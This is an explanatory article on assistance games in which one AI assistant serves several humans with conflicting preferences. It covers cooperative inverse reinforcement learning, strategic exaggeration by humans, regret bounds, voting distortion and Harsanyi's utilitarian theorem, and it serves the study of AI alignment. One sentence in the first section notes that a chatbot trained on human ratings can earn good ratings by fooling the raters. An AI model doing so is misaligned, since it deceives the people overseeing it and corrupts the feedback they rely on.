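# Assistance games with several humans: one AI assistant, many preferences

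## The assistance game with one human, and what a second human changes

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a human without knowing, at the start, what that human wants. The AI system (here "the assistant"; many papers say "robot") and the human act in the same environment. They share a score that measures how well things turn out for the human, but only the human knows the scoring rule. AI safety researchers use the model to study how a machine could learn people's preferences by working alongside them, instead of pursuing an objective that someone wrote in advance and may have gotten wrong.

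Most research on assistance games covers one assistant and one human. Since 2020, a smaller body of work has covered one assistant serving several people who want different things. Many of the properties that make the one-human game well behaved depend on there being only one human.

### One human

The standard version comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a person's preferences from their behavior, and addresses two defects in using that technique to build a helpful machine. The first is that an assistant that watches people make coffee in the morning and adopts the preferences it infers would want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the assistant the permanent objective of raising the human's reward, whatever that reward turns out to be. The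 second, deeper defect is that the technique assumes people behave as if nobody were learning from them. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the assistant little about making coffee, whereas someone who wanted it to learn would explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

So they made learning part of a game. In each round *t* the human and the assistant see the state of the world, *s*, and each takes an action, *a*. Both then receive the same reward, *R*, which depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ that stands for the human's preferences. The human observes θ. The assistant begins with only a probability distribution over what θ might be, and updates it as the human acts. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given what one has seen so far. Following Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, one can write what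 a human policy π_H and an assistant policy π_R together earn as

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

where R_t is the reward that both receive in round *t*, T is the number of rounds, γ (a number between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less, and the 𝔼 takes an average over chance events and over the possible values of θ. There is only one such formula. The assistant has no payoff of its own to set against the human's.

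A toy example from the 2016 paper shows how this affects behavior. The human and the assistant make office supplies, and θ is the value of a paperclip to the human, with a staple worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. If she thinks only about her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant, expecting her to act this way, infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead signals that she is close to indifferent by making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), although a human who ignored the assistant would do so only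 at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human in this model teaches and the assistant learns because they share a reward, without the human being programmed to teach or the assistant getting a bonus for learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that rate well, so a model can earn good ratings by fooling the raters. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that fooling the human gains the assistant nothing in an assistance game, because the score depends on θ itself.

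The assistant can also infer more from an action if it assumes that the human wants it to understand. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks and two candidate shapes, X and Y. The human's next block must go at the side for X, but can go at the side or on top for Y. The human wants X and builds at the side. An assistant that treats her as a solitary builder assumes that someone building Y would have done the same half the time. If it was 30% confident in X before her move, it is now 46% confident, so it builds Y, and no other move of hers would have stopped it. An assistant that expects to be informed concludes that she wants X, because someone who wanted Y would have built on top, a move that only Y explains.

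The game is still hard to solve because the assistant has to plan while uncertain about θ. This is intractable in general, and for years researchers solved only very small cases. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger case in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible plans the player has. With the assistant's help, their simulated player finished more of the house and placed or broke about 158 blocks, compared with 200 when playing alone. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

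*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first learning procedures with a proof of efficiency. Over many rounds, the reward that the human and the assistant obtain approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have obtained. No efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. So even two parties who agree completely about the goal can have serious trouble coordinating. In the one-human game, though, neither party has a reason to mislead the other, because they share the same goal.

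### Two humans and three options

Many systems already serve more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) lists recommender systems, autonomous vehicles and the algorithms that inform parole decisions. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants that developers built around one user but that came to involve other people. The largest group of cases came from workplaces and other organizations, but the review also covers households whose members give a smart-home assistant different temperature preferences. Users can also give directly contradictory instructions, as in a test scenario from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) where a chief executive tells the assistant to halt the development of new models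 while an engineer tells it to continue.

A footnote in the December 2020 paper by Fickinger and colleagues gives the smallest example of what goes wrong. Two humans share an assistant that must pick one of three options. Here the humans are named Ruth and Omar, and the options are thermostat settings A (cool), B (in between) and C (warm). Each human is a principal, meaning a human on whose behalf the assistant acts.

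| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B has the highest total and is nobody's favorite.

The entries are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that, when a person chooses between gambles, she prefers the one with the higher probability-weighted average. This gives Ruth's 0.4 a definite meaning. If she can choose between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with some probability and C otherwise, she should take the lottery only if the probability of A is above two thirds, because two thirds of 0.6 is 0.4.

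A ranking of the outcomes alone would not settle that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10, carrying the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it at home is worth 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4.

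If we multiply all of Ruth's utilities by ten, she makes the same choices, but the totals in the table change and A wins easily. The total of 0.8 is therefore meaningful only if Ruth's and Omar's scales are comparable. The example lines up the scales by making each person's utilities add up to 1, but this is a convention that no one could infer from their behavior.

It is unclear what the assistant should maximize for both humans, since it would choose A with Ruth alone and C with Omar alone. One modest requirement is that its policy be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. This rules out tossing a coin between A and C, which gives Ruth and Omar 0.3 each on average, because B gives each of them 0.4. But it doesn't help the assistant choose among A, B and C themselves, because every switch from one to another makes somebody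 worse off.

To choose among them, the assistant needs a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's utilities into a single number to maximize. The utilitarian rule uses the sum of the utilities, and the egalitarian rule uses the lowest one. Here both rules select B, with a total of 0.8 and a minimum of 0.4, but this agreement depends on Ruth and Omar's particular utilities. If they valued the compromise less and had utilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), the utilitarian rule would select A or C, with a total of 0.9 against 0.2 for B, while the egalitarian rule would still select B.

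In both versions, Ruth likes A best, then B, then C, and Omar has the reverse order, so an assistant that knew only the rankings could not tell which version it was in. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that works from rankings alone satisfies five conditions that each look reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen and others concluded that satisfactory social choices need richer information than rankings.

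That information is hard to get by watching. When Ruth controls the thermostat, she always sets it to A, and Omar always sets it to C. Nobody ever chooses B, and their choices would look the same if B were worth only 0.1 to each of them. With one human this does no harm, since the assistant only has to find her favorite. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020), the paper that first set out the several-human case, proves two theorems about an assistant that watches humans who always choose their favorite and then commits to one option for good. With one human, the assistant loses nothing compared with the best possible choice, but with several, there are preferences for which its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the thermostat example, an assistant that settles on A or C because it has seen people choose them loses 0.2 of total utility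 in every round.

The assistant could instead ask them for their numbers. But it now tries to maximize the total while Ruth still cares about her own utility, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, as Fickinger and colleagues put it. If Ruth claims that A is worth 1 to her and the other settings nothing, and Omar answers truthfully, the reported totals become 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, so the assistant picks A. Ruth's true utility rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but Omar's falls from 0.4 to 0, so the true total falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

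A rule is strategyproof if honesty is best for each person, whatever the others do. A majority vote between two settings is strategyproof, because voting against the one you prefer can only hurt its chances. Asking people for their utilities and maximizing the total is not strategyproof. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in 2016 that a group with competing objectives would call for something like mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result. Their own game had only one human, so the problem could not come up. If Ruth were the only principal, an honest report would already get her A.

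## The formal game with several humans

Fickinger and colleagues introduced the multi-principal assistance game in July 2020. They described it in words, as a game in which one assistant acts for N humans whose payoffs may differ widely, and formally defined only two special cases. The general definition below therefore extends the one-human game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, with as few changes as possible.

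### The definition

| | One human | N humans |
|---|---|---|
| States | a set of states of the world | the same |
| Actions in each round | one by the human, one by the assistant | one by each human, one by the assistant |
| Transitions | probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | the same, given all N + 1 actions |
| Preferences | θ, which only the human observes | θ₁ to θ_N, of which human *i* observes only θᵢ |
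| Human's reward | R, which depends on the state, the actions and θ | Rᵢ, which depends on the state, the actions and θᵢ |
| Assistant's goal | the human's reward | a social welfare function W of everyone's rewards |

The game starts with a random draw of the first state and all the θs from a distribution that everyone knows. Everyone then sees the state and everyone else's actions. Only the preferences are private, and Omar knows no more about Ruth's θ than the assistant does.

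As before, there are T rounds and a discount factor γ. Write $R_{i,t}$ for what human *i* receives in round *t*. Over the whole game she collects

$$G_i = R_{i,1} + \gamma R_{i,2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_{i,T}$$

Human *i* chooses her policy to maximize the average of $G_i$, given what she knows. The assistant chooses its policy to maximize the average of $W(G_1, \dots, G_N)$. When $N = 1$ and $W(G_1) = G_1$, the two goals are the same and the game reduces to the one-human game.

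The assistant's choice can depend on whether W is applied to whole courses of events or to single states. In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues apply W to what each person gets from a whole course of events, as above. In their July paper, they had applied it to the rewards in each state and had the assistant add up the results. The two methods agree if W is a sum, which both papers mostly use, but they can differ under the egalitarian rule. Suppose the assistant sets the temperature for two days in the version of the thermostat example where Ruth's utilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and Omar's are (0, 0.1, 0.9). Setting A today and C tomorrow gives each person a total of 0.9, while setting B on both days gives each of them 0.2. An assistant that applies the rule to two-day totals will therefore alternate. If it instead takes the minimum each day, alternation scores zero because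 one person gets nothing each day, so it chooses B twice.

### From a best joint policy to equilibria

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the one-human game reduces to an ordinary planning problem for a single decision-maker, which makes it easier than it looks. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both parties see and gives each of them a rule for acting. The human's rule specifies her action for each possible θ. In the solution, the assistant has to keep track only of the state and its own beliefs about θ. This works because neither party has any reason to depart from the coordinator's rules, since a departure that helped one would also help the other.

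A coordinator could also write rules for Ruth, Omar and the assistant, choosing the rules that maximize W. But Ruth would then ask whether she could get more by behaving differently. In the original thermostat example, A is best for Ruth, C for Omar and B for the assistant, so no joint policy is best for all three. More generally, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the difference between an environment that returns one shared reward and one that returns a separate reward to each party may be a single line of code, but with separate rewards there is no longer a best joint policy, "only equilibria".

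An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each party, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. It can be bad for everyone. For example, the earlier assistant accepts the utilities people report as true and maximizes their total. Ruth and Omar can each tell the truth or exaggerate by reporting a utility of 1 for their favorite setting and 0 for the others. Each table entry gives the setting the assistant picks, then Ruth's true utility and Omar's.

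| | Omar is truthful | Omar exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is truthful | B: 0.4, 0.4 | C: 0, 0.6 |
| Ruth exaggerates | A: 0.6, 0 | A or C by coin toss: 0.3, 0.3 |

Ruth does better by exaggerating, no matter what Omar does, and the same is true for Omar. The only equilibrium is for both to exaggerate, which gives each 0.3, while each would get 0.4 if both were honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though the assistant is trying to do its best for both.

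Bad equilibria exist in games with a shared reward too. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-player example in which both players earn nothing. Another outcome is better for both, but whoever moved toward it alone would incur a penalty. Once both players reach that outcome, they will stay there, whereas if Ruth and Omar agree to be truthful, each can still gain by breaking the agreement.

Ruth's decision is easier in the table than it usually is, because exaggerating is better for her whichever option Omar chooses. Usually her best policy depends on what Omar wants and does, and she doesn't know what he wants. The standard treatment comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 modeled this kind of ignorance as a random draw of everyone's preferences at the start of the game, with each player seeing only their own. The corresponding solution is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each player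 does the best they can for each set of preferences they might have, given their beliefs about the others.

Those beliefs can change the answer even when every payoff stays the same. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, an established firm must decide whether to fight a newcomer whose strength it can't observe. If strong and weak newcomers both enter, the firm should fight only when it thinks the chance of a strong one is below one third. The one-human game already requires an assumption about which preferences are likely, but with several humans the outcome also depends on what they assume about each other.

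In the general game, the assistant is also a player and doesn't have to believe what the humans tell it. If it expects exaggeration, it will treat "everything on A" as evidence only that A is Ruth's favorite, and rely on its prior beliefs about B. In both special cases below, Fickinger and colleagues study assistants whose designer fixes in advance a rule for turning human behavior into decisions, so only the humans act strategically.

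Only some research on conflicting preferences treats people as players. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of methods. The first trains a language model on several objectives at once, often with adjustable trade-offs. The second models the parties as players who may report strategically to influence the final model. Adjustable trade-offs are useful if people report their preferences honestly, but they don't give anyone a reason to do so.

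### Humans demonstrate, then the assistant acts

The first special case is multi-principal apprenticeship learning. In apprenticeship learning, a machine watches a human perform a task and then performs it itself. Here, each of N humans provides one or more demonstrations, and the assistant observes all of them and then acts alone. No human's demonstration directly affects another's reward, so the humans are in a game with one another only because the assistant's later actions affect all of their rewards.

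Let $\tau_i$ be the demonstration by human *i*, and let $g$ be the assistant's rule, which turns all the demonstrations into a course of action, possibly with some randomness. In the December version, the payoff of human *i* is

$$U_i = \beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(g(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N))\right]$$

The first term is what she gets out of the demonstration, and the second is what she gets out of the assistant's later behavior. The demonstration weight β sets how much the first counts relative to the second. If Ruth demonstrates by setting the thermostat to A for a day, the assistant then chooses B for a day, and β is 1, her payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If β is 0, the demonstration affects her payoff only by influencing what the assistant does later. Any loss from giving a misleading demonstration comes through the first term, so β will matter a great deal for honesty.

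The July paper writes the same trade-off with a weight α on the demonstration and 1 − α on the assistant's behavior. Dividing by 1 − α gives the formula above with β = α/(1 − α), so equal weights give β = 1, and α = 0.9 gives β = 9. Fickinger and colleagues note that α rises with the number of demonstrations a human gives and falls with the number of times the assistant acts. For example, ten days of demonstrations followed by one day of assistance would give β = 10.

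One natural rule for the assistant is to apply inverse reinforcement learning to each person separately, combine the estimated reward functions with W, and compute the best policy for the combined reward. If the assistant is still uncertain after inference, it should average W over the possibilities and maximize that average. When W is the sum, the assistant needs only one average reward function per person, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that, with one human, the assistant should act on its average estimate of the reward once the demonstrations are over. Averaging each person's reward first fails for the egalitarian rule. Suppose an option is equally likely to be worth 1 to Ruth and 0 to Omar, or 0 to Ruth and 1 to Omar. Each person's average is 0.5, but the worse-off person is certain to get 0.

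An assistant also needs to learn about more than the high points of each reward function, and people who simply do what they like best teach it little else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with a simulated human who steers a robot around a grid containing more than one rewarding area. A human who ignores the robot's need to learn goes straight to the best area and stays there, whereas a human who wants to teach visits both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions per condition, the robot did significantly better after the instructive demonstrations.

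With one human, such teaching is in her own interest, but for Ruth it may not be. By showing that she also likes B somewhat, she makes a compromise more likely. That helps her if the assistant would otherwise have chosen C, but hurts her if it would have chosen A.

### Humans choose among fixed options

If the world has no changing state and a demonstration consists of picking an option, apprenticeship learning becomes a vote in which voters also receive the option they vote for. The second special case, the multi-principal bandit apprentice, builds on this. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines (the "arms") with unknown payouts and must balance trying them out against playing the one that looks best.

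In Fickinger and colleagues' version of the standard problem, the humans already know what each option is worth to them, so their choices serve to inform the assistant. Each human's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In every round, the assistant either picks an option itself or lets one human pick. It then sees which option the human picked but not how much she enjoyed it.

The assistant wants to keep its regret low. Regret is the accumulated gap between the best option for the group and the options that were actually in force:

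$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w^* - w_{a_t})\right]$$

Here $w_a$ is the total utility of option *a*, $w^*$ is the highest such total, and $a_t$ is the option in round *t*. (The July paper uses the average per person, which only changes the scale.) Handing over control can lower the total utility, since a human in control serves herself rather than the group. Taking control too early can also lower it, since the assistant may settle on the wrong option.

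For comparison, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied an assistant helping a single human who makes mistakes. The assistant hears one suggestion per round and decides what to do with it. If the human knows her preferences and suggests her favorite more often than anything else, the assistant can follow the most frequent suggestion so far, and its total expected loss will stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If Ruth suggests A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, the paper's formula puts that limit at about 3.5 units of utility, less than she would lose in six days at C. An ordinary gambler, who has to discover the payouts, will have expected losses that grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

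The July paper models imperfect choice with a formula common in economics and machine learning. A human picks option *a* with probability proportional to $e^{k R_i(a)}$, where *k* measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. When *k* = 0 she picks at random, and when *k* is large she picks her favorite almost every time. The two theorems from the previous section (zero regret with one human, regret that can grow in proportion to T with several) assume that humans choose perfectly reliably and that the assistant watches and then commits. With one human, the watching adds no regret because she picks the best option throughout.

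The assistant never learns that B is second for both Ruth and Omar, because their choices are A and C in all three cases below. The columns list utilities for A, B and C in that order.

| Ruth | Omar | Totals | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | B |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4, 1.0 | C |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 | A |

Each option is the best one in some case, and watching for longer doesn't help the assistant tell the cases apart. This is a problem for any assistant, not only one that watches and then commits. Summed across the three cases, a round at A loses 0.6 (0.2, 0.4 and 0), a round at C also loses 0.6, and a round at B loses 1.2. Since the assistant sees the same things in all three cases, it behaves the same way in all three, so its losses across them add up to at least 0.6 per round. However it mixes watching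 and acting, it therefore loses an average of at least 0.2 per round in at least one case, which is at least 200 units of utility over 1,000 rounds.

The argument depends on Ruth and Omar always choosing from the full menu. If the assistant could take A off the menu, Ruth's next choice would reveal whether she prefers B or C, and taking C off would reveal whether Omar prefers A or B. From both choices, the assistant could distinguish the three cases in the table, but it still couldn't tell whether B is worth 0.4 or 0.1 to Ruth.

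### Mistakes carry information

Perfect reliability can be the worst case for this kind of learning. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some problems with just two actions, a perfectly rational person's behavior reveals nothing about her reward function, while the choice probabilities of a person who errs according to the formula above reveal it completely.

If *k* = 5 and Ruth's utilities are (0.6, 0.4, 0), she picks A about 71% of the time and B about 26%. If her utilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0), she picks A 97% of the time and B less than 2%. An assistant that knows *k* can infer her utilities from these frequencies, because she makes a mistake more often when it loses her less utility. So the linear regret in the July theorem comes partly from the assumption that people never make mistakes.

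This is of limited help in practice. At *k* = 50, Ruth would pick B only about once for every 22,000 times she picked A, so the assistant would wait a long time for evidence. The assistant also has to know *k*. Doubling *k* and halving all the differences between Ruth's utilities leaves her behavior unchanged, so an assistant that overestimates her reliability will underestimate how much she has at stake. Real people also err in ways the formula doesn't describe, for example by being shortsighted. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that an assistant that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could make worse estimates than if it had ignored the person's behavior.

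A larger group doesn't solve the problem if the assistant counts only favorites. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) analyzed very large electorates whose members follow the same choice formula, with utilities between 0 and 1. They measured each voting rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total the rule delivers. With 150 options and *k* = 5, picking the option with the most first-place votes has a distortion of at least about 73.

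Vote-splitting alone can produce a ratio of that order. In one example, 1.4% of the voters care only about option X, while everyone else gets nothing from X and is equally happy with any of the other 149 options. The majority scatters its votes over those 149 options, about half of the small group votes for X, and X wins. If the assistant instead hands control to a randomly chosen person, the worst-case ratio can come close to the number of options.

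Full rankings do much better. Under the Borda rule, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. With *k* = 5, Alipour and Goyal guarantee a ratio of at most about 5.1 for this rule, regardless of the number of options. That guarantee also depends on human error. The limit grows roughly linearly with *k*, and the Borda rule has no finite limit when voters rank perfectly according to their utilities.

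People who train chatbots often instead have many comparisons between two answers, pooled across raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that such data can't reliably identify the answer with the higher total utility, even when there are only two answers. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, they may prefer it slightly while the other 40% strongly prefer the second.

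With one comparison per person, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly into opposing camps. If each person compares the same pair twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves about half the time, whereas people with strong views will mostly repeat their answer. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which kinds of preferences a population contains and how common each is, which lets the designer optimize any social welfare function. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

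## Harsanyi's theorem: the case for maximizing a weighted sum

The definition of the multi-principal game does not specify the social welfare function W, and different choices of W can lead to different thermostat settings. The best-known argument for narrowing the choice comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose treatment of private information the game already uses. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he argued that anyone who accepts a few conditions on choice under risk must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Mill, Sidgwick and other earlier utilitarians had argued for much of their doctrine but assumed without argument that utilities should be added, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025).

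### The premises and the conclusion

The theorem is about preferences over gambles, such as "A with probability 0.3, otherwise C". It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The group's preferences over gambles satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

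Here "the group's preferences" means the ranking that the assistant acts on.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list four axioms. Preferences must cover every pair of gambles (completeness). If X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z (transitivity). If one gamble is better than another, it stays better when we mix the same chance of a third gamble into both (independence). If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mix of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse (continuity). Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function in the sense used so far, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

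Write $u_i$ for the utility of person *i* and V for the utility of the group. Then the conclusion is that, for every gamble,

$$V = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + \dots + a_N u_N + b$$

with fixed weights $a_1$ to $a_N$ and a constant *b* that doesn't affect the ranking.

Nothing so far makes the weights positive. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) note in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that Pareto indifference allows the group's preferences to be the opposite of everyone's. An assistant that always picks whatever its principals like least would satisfy all three premises, with a negative weight on each principal. A stronger condition, Strong Pareto, excludes this by requiring that if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group does too, and that if someone also strictly prefers it, so does the group. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) state in *The Utilitarian Relevance of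 the Aggregation Theorem* that under Strong Pareto one can choose weights that are all positive.

Once we fix the scales of V and of everyone's utilities, the weights are unique unless one person's utilities are a linear combination of the others' plus a constant. They are unique in the thermostat example. But if setting B were unavailable, any gain for Ruth would be an equal loss for Omar, and weights of 2 and 1 would give the same ranking as weights of 3 and 2, with A beating C by 0.6 in both cases.

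### Why it has to be a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using an example about fruit. Suppose the assistant shops for Ruth and Omar. Both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple has utility 0.7 for Ruth, and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Omar. Let V be 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. We want to find V when Ruth gets an apple and Omar gets a strawberry.

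Compare two ways of using a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ruth: apple, Omar: strawberry | both: coconut |
| Apart | Ruth: apple, Omar: coconut | Ruth: coconut, Omar: strawberry |

Either way, Ruth has an even chance of an apple and Omar has an even chance of a strawberry, and otherwise they get coconuts. Both are therefore indifferent between the two gambles, so the group must be indifferent too. Since the group also ranks gambles by average utility, and two coconuts count for 0, it follows that

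$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = V(\text{apple, coconut}) + V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

where Ruth's fruit comes first. In each term on the right, only one person gets anything better than a coconut. Ruth is indifferent between an apple and a 70% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), because that is what a utility of 0.7 means. If Omar gets a coconut in any case, he is indifferent as well, so V(apple, coconut) is 0.7 times V(banana, coconut). In the same way, V(coconut, strawberry) is 0.5 times V(coconut, banana). The answer is therefore 0.7 times one number plus 0.5 times another, and these two numbers are the weights. Ruth's weight is how good it is for the group when she gets her favorite and Omar gets his least favorite.

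Ruth and Omar can't have different temperatures in one room, so the thermostat case needs a more general version of the argument. If each person gets the same expected utility from two gambles, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is the group. V can therefore depend only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. A half-and-half mix of two gambles gives each person the average of their expected utilities from the two. Because the group satisfies the axioms, the mix's V is also the average of the two gambles' V. A function that behaves this way for every mixture can't curve, so for two people its graph is a plane, which is the graph of a weighted sum plus a constant.

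In the multi-principal game defined earlier, the assistant maximizes the average of W, so it automatically satisfies expected utility for the group. Pareto indifference must therefore fail if W is not a weighted sum, at least when the available gambles are varied enough. In the version of the thermostat example with utilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), Ruth and Omar both prefer a coin toss between A and C, which gives each an average utility of 0.45, to B, which gives each 0.1. But one of them always has 0 after the toss, so an assistant that maximizes the average of the lower utility will choose B against the wishes of both.

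### The supporting line

A simpler geometric fact also connects Pareto-optimality with weighted sums. If we plot Ruth's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Omar's on the vertical axis, then in the original example A is the point (0.6, 0), B is (0.4, 0.4) and C is (0, 0.6). The assistant can reach every point of the triangle with these corners by choosing at random among A, B and C.

If a point is Pareto-optimal, the triangle contains no point directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to the right, because such a point would be better for one person and no worse for the other. Because the triangle has no dents, we can draw a straight line through the Pareto-optimal point that leaves the whole triangle on one side. The slope of this supporting line gives the weights. For a mixture of A and B, the line runs along the edge between them, which gives Ruth a weight of 2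 and Omar a weight of 1. The weighted sum is 1.2 at A, at B and everywhere in between, so an assistant that maximizes it might choose A instead of the mixture.

The forum post *A fungibility theorem* gives the general result that if the set of policies is convex, as it is when the assistant can randomize, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum with nonnegative weights. Without randomization, a Pareto-optimal policy may not maximize any such sum. In the version where B is worth only 0.1 to each person, B is Pareto-optimal among the three settings but maximizes no weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, B scores 0.1, while at least one of A and C scores 0.45 or more.

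"Nonnegative" allows for a weight of zero, and an assistant with no weight on Omar may harm him without benefiting Ruth. If a fourth setting gave Ruth 0.6 and Omar 0.1, this assistant would be indifferent between that setting and A. However, some Pareto-optimal policies maximize no sum with positive weights. Suppose Ruth and Omar can have any utilities *x* and *y* between 0 and 1 with $x^2 + y^2 \le 1$. The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but the supporting line there is vertical, so Omar's weight is zero. With any positive weight on him, the assistant would move away from this point. If Ruth gives up 0.005, Omar gains about 0.1, and the ratio of his gain to her loss grows without bound as her loss shrinks. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, describes the usual remedy, which is to consider only "properly" efficient points, where this ratio is bounded. With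 a finite list of options and their mixtures, the region has straight edges, and every Pareto-optimal point maximizes some sum with positive weights.

The supporting-line argument differs from Harsanyi's theorem, although *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proves the theorem with a separating hyperplane, the same kind of line in more dimensions. The supporting-line argument starts from one policy and finds weights for it, without assuming that the group has preferences over gambles. These weights may change with every new decision, whereas Harsanyi's theorem uses one set of weights to rank all gambles. A rule can therefore pick a Pareto-optimal policy every time without maximizing any fixed weighted sum. Nash's bargaining solution is such a rule. Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that no group preference satisfying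 the expected-utility axioms generates it.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had a separate argument for adding utilities, first published in 1953. In it, an observer chooses how things will go for a group and has an equal chance of turning out to be any of its members. Greaves sets out the assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The members and the observer all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and when a gamble concerns only what happens to the observer as a particular member, such as Ruth, she adopts that member's preferences. It follows that she ranks policies by a sum of the members' expected utilities.

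This argument replaces the Pareto condition with the claim that the morally right ranking is the one such an observer would have. She has to compare being Ruth at setting A with being Omar at setting C, so her own preferences supply the comparison between people that the weights express in the 1955 theorem. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would protect the worst-off position, because he did not assume that they would maximize expected utility. A designer who distrusts the thought experiment can still accept the 1955 theorem, which doesn't depend on it. Weymark (2012, first published in 1991) describes both results as "weighted utilitarian" in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

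### People who cannot decide

Harsanyi's first premise requires that each person can compare any two gambles, but people are often unsure of their own tastes. Kurata and Nakamura model an unsure person with a set of utility functions. She prefers one gamble to another only if all the functions in the set rank it higher, and she reserves judgment when their rankings differ.

Weighted sums still apply after this change. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had already shown that under the usual Pareto condition, each utility function the group uses is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. But the group may ignore some of the functions in those sets. If Ruth and Omar are torn between the same two utility functions, an assistant could adopt one and drop the other. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by also requiring that if nobody thinks X is at least as good as Y, the group must not think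 so either. The group's set then has to include every combination of the members' utility functions. Like its principals, an assistant built this way will sometimes be unable to rank two options.

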